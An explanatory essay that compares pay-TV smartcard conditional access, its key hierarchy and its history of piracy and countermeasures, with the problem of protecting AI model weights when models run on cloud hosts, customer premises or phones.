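# Pay-TV smartcards and AI model weights: how far the comparison holds

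## How does pay-TV let only paying viewers watch a signal that everyone receives?

A pay-TV broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone. It relies on a smartcard, a plastic card with a small computer chip, to release the keys that unscramble it in the home of a customer the broadcaster does not trust. A company that sells the use of an AI model usually keeps the model in a data centre and sends out only answers. But Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) that customers can now run Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside their own data centres. The comparison raises the questions of which party in an AI service corresponds to the pay-TV customer, and what the record of smartcards implies for where developers should keep their most capable models and the safeguards around them.

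Pay-TV broadcasters use conditional access, a system that lets only authorised receivers unscramble the signal. A working group of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of broadcasters, drew up a general model of such systems for the start of digital television. *Functional model of a conditional access system* (EBU Project Group B/CA, 1995) separates two jobs that people often confuse. Scrambling makes the picture and sound unintelligible, while encryption protects the keys, which have to be sent with the scrambled signal so that receivers can use it.

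### Why the broadcaster can withhold only the key

*Encipherment and Conditional Access* (Guillou and Giachetti, 1994) describes several ways a cable company can limit what each home receives: it can leave a house off the network, fit a box whose filters pass only certain channels, or switch programmes to each home on request and keep the meter in the network, as a telephone company does. None of these methods works for a satellite or a transmitter mast, because every home in range receives the same signal, apart from a few transmission errors, without anyone there having to do anything.

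The basic broadcast also runs in one direction, so the broadcaster cannot check who is watching and a receiver cannot request permission to show a programme. Some decoders had a modem that provided a return path, and the EBU group thought the benefits of this far exceeded the costs. But some households had no telephone, or none in the room with the television, and the system had to serve them too. The equipment that decides whether to show a programme therefore has to be in the home, where the customer can pick it up and take it away.

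The broadcaster can still scramble the programme before transmitting it and sell the means of unscrambling it. Discret 1, an early French system that Canal-Plus used for about 3.5 million subscribers, did this simply. Each month every subscriber received a letter with a code and typed it on the decoder's keypad, and a small processor inside the decoder turned the code into a 16-bit key that was valid for that month. The codes differed from one decoder to the next, so a neighbour's letter was no use, but every decoder produced the same key. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 different keys, which Guillou and Giachetti considered the major cause of piracy against the system, though they also point out that the channel grew up on it and earned a lot of money.

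The obvious remedy is a longer key that changes every few seconds, but such a key changes too often to send by post. The keys have to go out in the broadcast, in a form that only authorised cards can read. Most of the machinery of conditional access exists to do this.

### From the scrambler to the screen

The key that unscrambles the programme is called the control word, and the broadcaster replaces it every few seconds. In the simplest digital version, the transmitter feeds the control word into a generator that produces a long string of apparently random bits. The scrambler flips each bit of the programme that lines up with a one in this string and leaves the rest alone. A receiver with the same control word can generate the same string and flip the same bits back, which restores the picture.

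Control words have become longer over time, but their lifetimes have changed less. The EBU group gave a typical length of 60 bits, while ETSI's *Support for use of the DVB Scrambling Algorithm version 3* (2014), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, gives 128 bits. The EBU group put the lifetime at 2 to 10 seconds. Kuhn's *TV-Crypt Terminology and Introductory Literature* (1999) gives 2.5 seconds for VideoCrypt, the system of the British broadcaster BSkyB, and about 10 seconds for EuroCrypt, a European standard. ITU's *Conditional-access systems for digital broadcasting* (2017), a recommendation of the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists among other examples a Japanese system that typically changes its key every two seconds and an international standard that allows anything from about a second to a minute.

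A control word's length makes it hard to guess, and its short lifetime limits the harm when it leaks. Each one lasts ten seconds, so a two-hour film uses 720 control words, and a person who obtains one can watch only ten seconds of the film.

The broadcaster encrypts the control word and sends it in an entitlement control message (ECM), along with the conditions for releasing it. Every receiver gets the same ECM. The receiver has no key to open it, so it passes the message to the card.

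A second kind of message, the entitlement management message (EMM), grants, renews or removes viewing rights on one card or a group of cards. In the system that Guillou and Giachetti describe, an EMM can also address every card at once. EMMs usually travel in the broadcast too, but the broadcaster can send them over a telephone line instead. It sends each card far fewer EMMs than ECMs.

When an ECM arrives, the card first verifies a cryptographic checksum, which shows that the message came from the broadcaster unaltered. The PC2 card, used with EuroCrypt, stops processing any message that fails this check, and a random string of bytes has about a one in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of passing. The card then compares the conditions in the ECM with the rights that earlier EMMs stored in its memory. In the ITU recommendation's two examples, the date must fall within the subscription period or the viewer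 must accept a charge. If the conditions hold, the card gives the decrypted control word to the receiver, which unscrambles the signal.

Competing systems can share one broadcast because they all use the same control word, which the broadcaster sends in several ECMs, one for each make of card. The EBU group likened this to a large house with several front doors, each with its own lock.

### Which keys the cards share

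Two further layers of keys protect the control word. Their names vary a lot between sources, so the table lists the variants. The plain terms in the first column are the ones to remember.

| Key | Other names | Who has it | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control word | Scrambling key | Every authorised receiver, for the moment | The programme | Seconds |
| Service key | Work key, authorisation key, operation key | Every card with access to the service | The control word in the ECM | Typically months |
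| Card key | User key, distribution key, master key | Usually one card; sometimes a group | The service key in the EMM | Long-lived |

The figure of months for the service key comes from TV Tech's *Conditional access*, a trade article that follows the chain in the order a card does: the key held in the card opens the service key, the service key opens the control word, and the control word opens the programme. In symbols, let E(k, m) stand for message m encrypted under key k. Leaving out checksums and addresses, the two messages are then

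ECM = E(service key, control word + conditions)

EMM for card *i* = E(card key *i*, service key + rights of card *i*)

Only the second line has an *i* in it. That is where the system tells one customer from another.

Nobody broadcasts without the middle layer, because encrypting each control word separately for each card would take too much capacity. With ten million cards and a new 60-bit control word every ten seconds, the encrypted keys alone would need roughly 60 million bits a second. The long-distance digital television links that Guillou and Giachetti discuss carried 34 to 45 million bits a second in total, picture included. A shared service key replaces the separately encrypted control words with one short ECM for the whole audience. The messages to individual cards can then be sent more slowly. Roscrypt, a Russian system in the ITU recommendation, can handle 1,000 subscribers a second,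 so one round of messages to ten million cards would take nearly three hours, which is fast enough for a monthly renewal.

The operator can calculate each card's key by encrypting the card's address under a master key, so it doesn't have to keep a list of ten million keys. Engineers call this method diversification. The customer's card contains only the calculated key. The master key stays on the operator's premises in special cards, which Guillou and Giachetti call mother cards. They call the viewers' cards daughter cards.

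The drawback of this arrangement is that a very large number of homes contain the same service key. It also leaves open what a subscriber has bought, which EBU members debated at length. One view was that the entitlement is the key itself, so whoever has the service key may watch. This is easy to understand but awkward to run, because removing a single subscriber means changing the key for the whole audience. If the new key is sent over the air, it also reaches any pirate who has copied a genuine card and keeps paying for the original. The other view was that the entitlement is a right to use the key under certain conditions, which the card stores and enforces. The operator can then change one customer's conditions without affecting anyone else.

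Guillou and Giachetti preferred the second view, which is clearly more practical but relies more on the card. A customer whose subscription has ended may still own a card containing a working service key, and then only the card's own check prevents them from watching the programme.

### Ten seconds of viewing, and a missed payment

When a subscriber changes channel, the receiver uses a table in the broadcast to find the new channel's ECMs and passes the current one to the card. The card checks it and returns a control word, and the picture appears. The EBU group suggested one second as a sensible upper limit for changing channels. To keep the change quick, the transmitter repeats each ECM, so a viewer who arrives in the middle of a ten-second period does not have to wait for the next period.

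The film reaches the receiver in small packets. Two bits at the head of each packet show whether it is scrambled and, if so, whether it needs the "even" or the "odd" key. Suppose the first ten seconds use an even key. Shortly before they end, an ECM arrives with the next control word, which is odd. Its label differs from the previous ECM's, which under the ETSI specification means that the contents have changed, so the receiver can use the label to ignore repeats. The card repeats its check and returns the odd control word, which the receiver holds ready. When the first odd packet arrives, the receiver switches keys without interrupting the picture. The old even control word is then useful only to someone who recorded those ten seconds.

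When a subscriber's payment fails, two separate systems handle it. The subscriber management system sends the bills and holds the names and addresses. The subscriber authorisation system sends the over-air messages and needs only the cards' serial numbers. The management system might begin with an on-screen message asking the customer to get in touch about the account. If no money comes, it tells the authorisation system to disable the card. The authorisation system then puts the corresponding EMM into two queues, one for immediate transmission and one that repeats it in a regular cycle.

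The broadcaster has to repeat these messages because it gets no confirmation that a card has received them. The decoder may be unplugged, or the card may be in a drawer. The EBU group mentioned that messages enabling a card might stay in the cycle for a month or so, while disabling messages might stay there indefinitely. This difference makes sense because a customer who has paid will telephone if the enabling message doesn't arrive, while a customer who has stopped paying benefits if the disabling message is lost. Some customers blocked the disabling messages deliberately. Kuhn lists a device called a blocker, which sits between the card and the decoder and keeps deactivation messages away from the card. An expiry date is a better protection against this, since the rights then lapse unless a new message renews them.

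After the card processes the disabling message, the house still receives the scrambled film and the ECMs, but the card stops returning control words. When the customer pays the bill, another EMM restores the service without an engineer's visit or a new card.

### Why the lasting secrets sit in the card

Encryption protects the messages on their way to the card, but it doesn't stop someone who can read the keys out of the card or change its memory so that the check always succeeds. Defending against these attacks requires tamper resistance, which means designing a device so that it is hard for the person holding it to read or change the secrets inside. Guillou and Giachetti write that the device must carry out "the commands of its master and not the wishes of its user". For the same reason, they hold that it must remain the operator's property even though it is kept in the user's home.

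The security processor can also go inside the receiver, as it did with Discret 1, but then the operator has to own every receiver and control its manufacture and repair, and a household that subscribes to three operators needs three receivers. A removable card avoids this. Because the receiver then contains no lasting secret, any manufacturer can build it and any shop can sell it. The receiver still handles control words, but they expire within seconds.

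A card is also cheap to replace. The EBU group listed replacing cards as one way to recover from a piracy attack, and noted that systems with the same functions built into the decoder do not usually allow this. This mattered in practice, because customers and pirates broke several generations of cards. A designer also has a better chance of protecting one small chip than a whole television receiver. According to Kuhn, a card of the 1990s had a few hundred bytes of working memory and a few kilobytes of permanent storage. That is enough for some keys, a list of rights and a short program.

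Newer systems have moved away from the card. The ITU recommendation also allows the security functions to sit in the receiver, or in a larger plug-in module that unscrambles the signal too. A later Japanese standard lets broadcasters replace the security software by download. An ordinary smartcard, though, has to send the control word to the receiver inside the customer's home. This makes control-word sharing possible, where someone passes on the keys released by one genuine card so that others can watch without paying.

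The EBU group wrote that no conditional-access technology could deliver perfect security. It asked only that the system, with the help of anti-piracy law, make piracy difficult or uneconomic enough to keep evasion small. This is a reasonable aim for a television channel, because a broadcaster can lose some revenue to pirates every month and still make a profit.

### Weights, APIs and hosts

An AI model such as Claude consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers learned in training. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and owns the weights. Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of suitable machines and calculating with them. The software turns a user's text into numbers and combines these with the weights, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to get a probability for each possible next piece of text. It selects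 one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it by further training. The weights do not expire, unlike pay-TV decryption keys, which expire after ten seconds.

Most customers never receive the model's weights. They use an API, an interface through which they send requests to the model and receive answers. The host is the party with physical or administrative control of the machines on which the model runs, and it may or may not be the developer. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claude on-premises* that companies wanting to use Claude previously had to send their requests to somebody else's cloud, such as Anthropic's, Google's or Amazon's AWS.

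The offer of December 2026 splits the host's role between AWS and the customer, while Anthropic owns the weights. According to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026), the customer supplies the electricity and space in its own building, and AWS operates the machines. Cornelißen adds that the customer's staff send requests through the same APIs as before, and that the installation serves only that customer or a group it chooses, such as several public authorities of one country.

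## Which part of an AI service corresponds to the decoder in the home?

A decoder is a piracy risk because the broadcaster does not trust the person who has it at home. To find its counterpart in an AI service, it helps to ask who physically holds the developer's secrets and whether that person would gain by taking them.

Ross Anderson, in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (2001), a talk at a security workshop, observed that people mostly use tamper-resistant hardware where the parties distrust each other. In nuclear treaty verification the Americans do not trust the Russians, and the Pentagon does not trust its own commanders in the field. With prepaid electricity, a central authority relies on hundreds of regional vendors to sell the tokens and needs some way to stop them running off with the cash. In pay-TV the distrust is between the operator and the customer. The customer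 has the master key at home, and the operator does not trust the customer not to use it. (By "master key" Anderson must mean the lasting secret inside the card, since the operator's own master key never leaves its premises.)

A mobile phone's SIM card also contains a secret key, which identifies the subscriber to the network. But Anderson saw no real motive for subscribers to break into their own SIMs. The card is a convenient place to keep the key, and it prevents a few frauds, such as copying the SIM in a rental car's phone. Bank security modules, a third case, are sealed computers that handle customers' PINs. Banks use them because they don't want to trust each other's programmers.

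To be in the pay-TV customer's position, a person must both hold somebody else's lasting secret and have a reason to extract it. Anderson described such a person as "simultaneously your customer and your enemy" and expected the threat from them to be more or less continuous.

### Three parties and two sets of secrets

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes three parties involved in running a model. The model owner is usually the developer, but it can also be a company that has adapted another firm's model with its own data. The data owner is the user, who supplies the input and receives the answer. The service provider is the host, which may be a cloud company or a computing service on the customer's own site. Some hosts only rent out machines, on which the developer builds its own service.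 Others offer the model through their own API, as Amazon does with Bedrock.

The developer wants to keep secret the weights and the model's architecture, which is roughly the order and layout of its calculations. The user wants to keep the questions and answers secret. The host wants to be able to assure both of them that it can't see their secrets. For design purposes, Pattern Labs and Anthropic have each party treat the other two as potential thieves. Even if the host is honest, a hacker who has broken into its systems, or a dishonest employee there, has much the same access as a dishonest host would.

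In pay-TV the customer has little to hide from the broadcaster, so the distrust is mainly on the broadcaster's side. In an AI service the user and the developer distrust each other, and solving the user's problem can make the developer's worse. Suppose a bank is not allowed to send its customers' records to an outside data centre. It can ask to have the machine installed in its own building instead, which keeps the records there but brings the weights there too. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Amazon's on-premises service addresses restrictions of this kind and will carry OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

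### Applying the test

An ordinary API user fails the first step of the test because they have no device to open and no key to extract. This is true even of a hostile user, though one may learn something about the model by collecting many answers. The arrangement is more like a cable network that keeps the meter on the company's side than like satellite television.

If the developer runs the model in its own data centre, no outside party holds the weights either, though the developer's employees work close to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models with dangerous capabilities, the developer may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer cannot read them directly. Anderson had a related worry about the traditional banking practice of keeping a server in a vault. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Bill, officials could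 take keys from a firm's staff and forbid the staff from telling the firm. A vault would not prevent this, because the people inside it would have to obey.

A cloud host does hold the weights, in the sense that they are in its machines' memory, but it has a weaker motive for taking them. Stealing a client's model would put the rest of its business at risk, so in this respect the host is more like a bank with a security module than a household with a pirate card. The larger risk probably comes from individual employees and intruders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell systems meant to keep their own operators away from a client's secrets. These systems offer attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software is running.

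In an on-premises installation, the customer keeps the machine behind its own locked door. Most companies that buy one presumably want to use the model rather than copy it, and the developer knows who they are and can sue them. A government is a more difficult customer because it may also run an intelligence service. Amazon lists government agencies in a national AI programme among the groups that might share an installation. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale describes weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft.

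An on-premises machine also needs people to service it. Anderson recalled that many weaknesses of bank security modules in the 1980s came from maintenance access. An engineer who came to change the battery could disable the alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers fixed this by moving the battery outside the sealed part, so that nothing inside needed servicing. Doing the same with racks of computers seems very hard.

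The closest match to the pay-TV household is the owner of a phone with a built-in model. The manufacturer sells the phone to millions of strangers, any of whom can open it at home, and some would like to reuse the model elsewhere or remove its safeguards. An attacker would gain less, however, because a model that fits on a phone is far less capable than the largest ones. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, fall outside the comparison because their weights are not secret.

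The table compares the arrangements. The bulk data is the scrambled programme for pay-TV and the encrypted weights for a model. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary storage because they are useless without the key.

| Arrangement | Who has the bulk data | Who has the key | Who can open the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV by satellite | Everyone in range | The customer, inside the card | The customer |
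| API, developer's own data centre | The developer | The developer | The developer's staff |
| API, cloud host | The host | The developer or the host; the host's machine needs it to load the model | The host's staff |
| On-premises | The customer's building | The developer or the host; the machine in the building needs it to load the model | The customer, and whoever services the machine |
| Phone with a built-in model | The phone's owner | The phone's owner, inside the phone | The phone's owner |

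The API user appears in neither of the API rows. So the decoder's counterpart is the machine that runs the model, and the pay-TV customer's counterpart is whoever can open that machine. With a cloud host, that person is not the one who pays for the answers, though the two may well be the same if the machine is on the AI customer's own premises.

### Eight bytes and a terabyte

The match is much weaker in what the device has to protect. Pay-TV keeps its lasting secrets in the card and leaves the heavy work of unscrambling to the receiver, which gets only the control word.

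Consider a channel that transmits 5 million bits a second. A control word in the common European scrambling system is 8 bytes long, according to Farncombe's *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009), a white paper from a television consultancy. If it lasts ten seconds, it opens

5,000,000 bits per second × 10 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6.25 million bytes

or about 6 megabytes of television. The corresponding figure for a large model is the size of the secret itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each,

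1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A terabyte is 125 billion times the size of the control word. A channel that changes its control word every ten seconds uses about 3.2 million of them a year, or 25 megabytes. A terabyte would therefore hold about 40,000 years of one channel's control words.

A short key can encrypt a terabyte of weights as easily as a film, so size is not the main difficulty. If the developer encrypts the weights before sending them to a host, a thief who copies the file from storage gets nothing of immediate use. Up to this point the arrangement resembles pay-TV, in that many people may be able to copy the large encrypted file but few should have the small key.

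Each control word decrypts a different ten seconds of television, while the key to the weights decrypts the same weights every time. The developer could re-encrypt the weights under a new key every day, but a thief who had read them the day before would still have the current weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against using one key for too many copies of a model. This limits how many stored copies a leaked key can decrypt, but a thief needs only one. They also warn that a thief can keep an encrypted file for years, hoping that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

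The weights also stay decrypted for longer than the control word. The machine must decrypt them to calculate with them, and they remain so for as long as it serves the model, which may be months. The control word is decrypted for only seconds while the receiver uses it. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid exposing the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for models of this scale and speed.

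The most important mismatch is probably that a television receiver can do most of its processing without handling a lasting secret, whereas an AI model's lasting secret, its weights, is used in the processing itself. Every component that handles the weights in readable form therefore needs protection, including the memory and the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. A very large model usually runs on several accelerators, so the connections between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the security of these connections outside the scope of their paper and treated the accelerator as a single device. This is a significant omission because very large models are the ones whose weights are most worth stealing.

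The size of the weights helps the defender a little. Sending a terabyte over a connection of 100 million bits a second takes about 22 hours, and somebody may notice the transfer. Sending a control word over the same connection takes less than a millionth of a second. The advantage is smaller when the thief can carry a disk out of the building.

### What one leak costs

A leaked control word costs the broadcaster only ten seconds of one channel. The broadcaster changes it so often, as Pellerin explains in *Conditional Access System for Digital TV* (1992), a paper on the EuroCrypt standard from the electronics company Philips, because a subscriber could otherwise hand it to the neighbours. (Guessing is no use to a pirate either. Trying every possible 60-bit control word, at one per television frame, would take about a billion years.)

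The designers of the later European system reasoned in the same way. They assumed that no one could capture a control word and get it to another receiver in time to use it. Farncombe explains that they therefore did not require any protection for the control word between the card and the part of the receiver that unscrambles the picture. They also wanted any receiver to work with any company's conditional-access system, which was easier if this step stayed open.

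Fast home internet connections made the assumption false. One modified receiver could send its control words to many others while the words were still valid. By the figures above, the stream of control words is 6.4 bits a second, roughly a millionth of what the channel needs. The short key that saves capacity in the broadcast is also easy to pass on. But the pirates still depend on a genuine card to release a new control word every ten seconds. If the broadcaster finds that card and disables it, they lose the channel.

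Losing a card's long-term keys is more serious and can mean replacing every subscriber's card. This is expensive, but afterwards the old keys no longer decrypt new programmes.

A developer whose weights leak has no counterpart to the EMM that removes a card's viewing rights. The thief doesn't need the original machine, a paid account or any further message from the developer, and can make as many copies as they can store. In this respect the weights are more like the film than the key, since a person with an unencrypted copy of a film needs nothing more from the broadcaster. Unlike a film, though, the weights let the thief put new questions to the model and train it further. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, so the thief acquires those capabilities.

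Weights also lose commercial value as developers release better models. Few customers will pay for last year's model if a better one is available at the same price, so a developer's lost sales from an old leak should shrink over time. The risk of misuse falls less, because a model that can help someone break into a computer system keeps that ability after a newer one goes on sale, although defenders may have improved in the meantime. A pay-TV operator can estimate its loss from how many people watch without paying and for how long, but the harm from stolen weights depends much more on who has them, which the developer may never find out.

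### A box that runs the model and keeps the weights

A commenter on an internet forum proposes a machine-learning version of the bank security module. The developer would load the weights into the device's permanent memory. The device would run the model and return answers but have no function for reading the weights out. The commenter adds that if the device were secure enough against physical attack, it could run closed models on a user's premises, and that there might be a market for this.

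Such a device would bring back the pay-TV arrangement, with the lasting secret sealed inside something the customer holds. The obvious difficulty is scale, since the sealed part would have to store a terabyte and do all the model's arithmetic. The security modules Anderson worked with were basically PCs in steel cases, with a switch that erased the memory when anyone opened the lid. IBM's more elaborate 4758 enclosed a processor and an encryption chip in a layer of tamper-sensing material.

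Anderson was by then fairly satisfied with the hardware and more worried about the commands that such a module accepts. Visa's module had about 60 commands, and the standard software for IBM's had more than 100, a set that IBM presented as comprehensive. Anderson disliked this because people pay for a security processor so that there are some things it cannot do.

Anderson had learned this from a module he designed. A bank was moving its customers to longer account numbers and asked for a command that would let them keep their old PINs. He supplied it and warned the bank that it was dangerous and should be removed as soon as the job was done, but the bank left it in place. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers realised that the command could be used to work out the managing director's PIN without opening the module's case or taking a key, and luckily told the boss.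 A module for AI models could have far fewer commands, perhaps little more than text in and text out, but the developer would still have to make sure that no command or combination of commands revealed the weights.

A device with some of these features already exists. The Next Platform (2026) reports that the start-up Taalas encodes the weights of a finished model directly in the transistors of a chip. Taalas did this for speed, because the chip no longer has to move the weights between memory and processor, but it also means that there is no ordinary file of weights to copy. But whoever owns the chip has the weights in permanent physical form, and the developer cannot change them without replacing the chip.

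## What happened when hostile customers held the smartcards?

Pay-TV companies have already put millions of sealed devices into the homes of people they did not trust. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) reviewed attacks on these and similar devices and concluded that people routinely broke smartcards.

In 1991, IBM engineers published a scheme that sorts attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders (class I) may know little about the system, have only moderately sophisticated equipment, and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders (class II) have specialised training, may be able to reach most of the system, and often own very good instruments. Funded organisations (class III) can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced tools and recruit insiders. A government customer with an intelligence service would belong in class III.

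A European signals agency had described a series of Dallas Semiconductor chips as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn, a clever outsider on IBM's scale, extracted all the secrets of some pay-TV systems that relied on one of them. He did it in less than three months, in a student laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, with an ordinary computer and about $300 of extra equipment.

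The classes also overlap more than the scheme suggests. Students sometimes use professional equipment in their projects, and pirates who could not afford a machine costing several million dollars rented time on one. The rent later fell to about a hundred dollars an hour, according to a chapter of Anderson's textbook also called *Tamper Resistance* (2020).

Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is whether the attacker can be alone with the device. A bank keeps its security module in a computer room where staff can watch it, so fairly simple protection may be enough. A pay-TV customer can work on a card in private for months, and can get several more to practise on. After reading a draft of the paper, a senior official at a government agency told them that designers could not keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and could only make the attack slower and more expensive.

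### Why pirates chose television

Anderson first heard a smartcard salesman's pitch in 1986, when he worked for a bank. The salesman assured him the cards must be secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. Executives later told Anderson that until about 1995 none of their customers would pay for serious security. The lack of serious security did little harm while the main use was the SIM card, which subscribers had no reason to break into.

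Satellite television gave people more reason to attack the cards. A satellite's signal covers most of Europe, but operators had usually bought the rights to a film for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere. In 1993 *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had watched on British satellite channels for years, was scrambled, and Germans had no legal way to buy access. Anderson says this led many keen young computer science and engineering students to look for weaknesses in the cards.

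Professional pirates, unlike students, attack cards for money. Radboud University's lecture slides *attacking smartcards* suggest that pay-TV cards offer professionals the best business case and SIMs the worst. The shared keys probably explain much of the difference. A copied pay-TV card opens the same channels in any house the satellite reaches, and the broadcaster cannot see who is watching, whereas a copied bank card gives access to one person's account, whose withdrawals the bank can see.

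Other cards also attracted attackers once there was money in them. Fraudsters made their own cards for German payphones. In early 1995 somebody cloned a card that gave Portuguese farmers a rebate on fuel, and conspired with petrol stations to put other people's purchases on the copies. The scheme reportedly brought in about $30 million. So the pay-TV card was the first smartcard that large numbers of people had a good reason to break, but it was not uniquely weak.

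### BSkyB and the Dublin mail-order trade

By the middle of 1995 BSkyB was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by post from Dublin, according to Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020). Replacing the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, so operators did not want to replace them more than once a year. Pirates could copy a new card within months, so operators had to find ways to fight back while the compromised cards were still in use.

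Pay-TV companies bought pirate cards and studied how they differed from genuine ones. They could then broadcast a message that made the copies calculate a wrong control word while genuine cards still calculated the correct one. They also shipped cards with spare keys. When a pirate version appeared, they broadcast a message that switched the genuine cards to those keys.

Operators decided when to switch off pirate cards partly on commercial grounds. Pirates raced each other to market, and one who sold a 99% correct copy after three weeks would beat a rival who needed three months to reach 99.9%. The operator gained by waiting until the winner had many customers before switching off the copies. By then the winner had put the other pirates out of business, and many more people learned that pirate cards were a bad purchase. But if the operator waited too long, the pirate could afford a better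 laboratory.

Some responses did not require re-engineering the card. One cable station advertised a free T-shirt and hid the phone number from its legitimate viewers, so everyone who called was a pirate's customer.

One serious leak came from a second-hand PC rather than a card. The buyer looked through its disk out of curiosity and recovered a pay-TV operator's complete subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts could then write software that behaved like a subscriber's card but ignored commands to switch off. Anderson calls this perhaps the most powerful of the amateur attacks. An AI developer that worries only about the machines on customers' premises could make the same mistake with an old backup at its own offices.

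Eventually, card makers built secret algorithms into the chip's circuits, where pirates could not simply read them out as software. Only a handful of laboratories could still extract them. The industry gave many of these laboratories consultancy contracts or sponsorship and watched the rest.

BSkyB also pursued the people who sold pirate cards. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to work out the design of BSkyB's card and sold copies through a front company in Ireland. BSkyB's security consultants placed a spy in his Dublin sales office, and she photocopied enough documents to prove he was running the business from Britain. The British authorities did not want to prosecute, so BSkyB brought a private prosecution and won. Cary escaped from an open prison and fled on a dead man's passport, but BSkyB's detectives found him in New Zealand.

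### DirecTV's long preparation

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, had trouble with pirates almost from its start in 1994. Pirates did much of the work of breaking its cards in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to sell its service and selling hacked cards was not a crime. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes a four-year fight over one generation of cards, the H card, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. A hacked H card opened every channel and had once sold for several hundred dollars on the street.

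DirecTV could reprogram cards over the air, and at first it broadcast software that looked for hacked cards and damaged them. Pirates learned to block these changes. DirecTV then began sending updates of a few harmless-looking bytes and programmed its receivers to reject any card that lacked them, so the pirates had to accept each update to keep watching. In November 2000, after 63 updates, they realised that the updates together formed a program that could permanently disable their cards.

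DirecTV gave the command on Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl (Next TV, *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*). "It turned all these cards into ice scrapers," a Californian pirate told The Register. Estimates of the number of disabled cards range from thousands (The Register) to hundreds of thousands (Los Angeles Business Journal).

The effect of DirecTV's countermeasure did not last. The newer HU card had resisted tampering better, but hacked versions were already on sale, and pirates who used a PC in place of a card reportedly noticed no effect. Websites soon filled with advertisements for a "Black Sunday Fix", according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. A DirecTV spokesman called the countermeasure a short-term solution.

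In the spring of 2002 DirecTV began replacing all its cards with a fourth generation. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that the company planned to post more than 15 million cards to over 10 million customers within six months. Each card cost less than $10, but DirecTV put the total, including postage, printing and telephone support, at "several tens of millions of dollars".

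A rough calculation suggests why it was willing to pay. DirecTV's average revenue in 2001 was $58.70 per subscriber per month. If 200,000 households with pirate cards had subscribed instead, they would have brought in

200,000 × $58.70 × 12 = about $141 million a year

or 2.5% of that year's revenue. This overstates the loss from those households, since many would have given up the channels rather than pay for them. But even if only a third had subscribed, the replacement could have paid for itself in a year or two.

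### The lawsuits against NDS

The pirates in these stories were hobbyists and small businesses, but two pay-TV companies alleged that they had faced a rival with a professional laboratory. NDS, controlled by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, made conditional-access systems and supplied DirecTV. Canal+ in France and Kudelski in Switzerland made competing systems.

Canal+ sued NDS in California in 2002, alleging that NDS engineers in Israel had cracked the Canal+ card and that an NDS employee had leaked the code to a website called DR7.com, according to Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*. Counterfeit cards then turned up in pubs, clubs and market stalls. ITV Digital, a British broadcaster, reportedly blamed the piracy for £100 million of losses. Canal+ estimated its own damages at more than $1 billion. NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless",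 according to Next TV's *Canal Plus*. No court ruled on the claims, because Canal+'s parent company dropped the case as part of the sale of its Italian pay-TV business to News Corporation.

DirecTV also sued NDS, in September 2002, but over contracts and trade secrets, and NDS brought counterclaims the next month. This case also ended with a purchase. DirecTV's *Form 10-K* for 2003 records that both sides' claims lapsed when News Corporation bought 34% of DirecTV's parent company. An NDS executive quoted in Satellite Today's *NDS Still Hopeful For U.S. Deal* (2003) had attributed the earlier pause in the case to "commercial pragmatism", since it made little sense to fight a customer.

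EchoStar, DirecTV's main satellite competitor, used cards based on Kudelski's technology. In December 2000, somebody posted information on the internet that compromised them. In a case that went to a jury, EchoStar alleged that NDS had set up a group of engineers, the "Black Hat Team", to hack the card and was responsible for the leak. In *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the cost of replacing all of EchoStar's cards at over $94 million. Satellite Today (2008) puts the number of cards at more than 9 million, which works out to about $10 a card.

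EchoStar claimed nearly $2 billion. After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury rejected EchoStar's theory that NDS was responsible for the posting. But it found that NDS had once intercepted EchoStar's signal without permission while testing a piracy method, a fact NDS had never disputed. For this the jury awarded actual damages of $45.69, which were then tripled by law, and $1,500 in statutory damages.

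Both sides welcomed the verdict. EchoStar, by then called Dish Network, said it was pleased that the jury had found violations of the law, and the Kudelski Group (2008) announced that EchoStar had won. According to Daswani's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*, NDS said the verdict confirmed that EchoStar's troubles came from Kudelski's inferior technology, a question the jury had not needed to decide.

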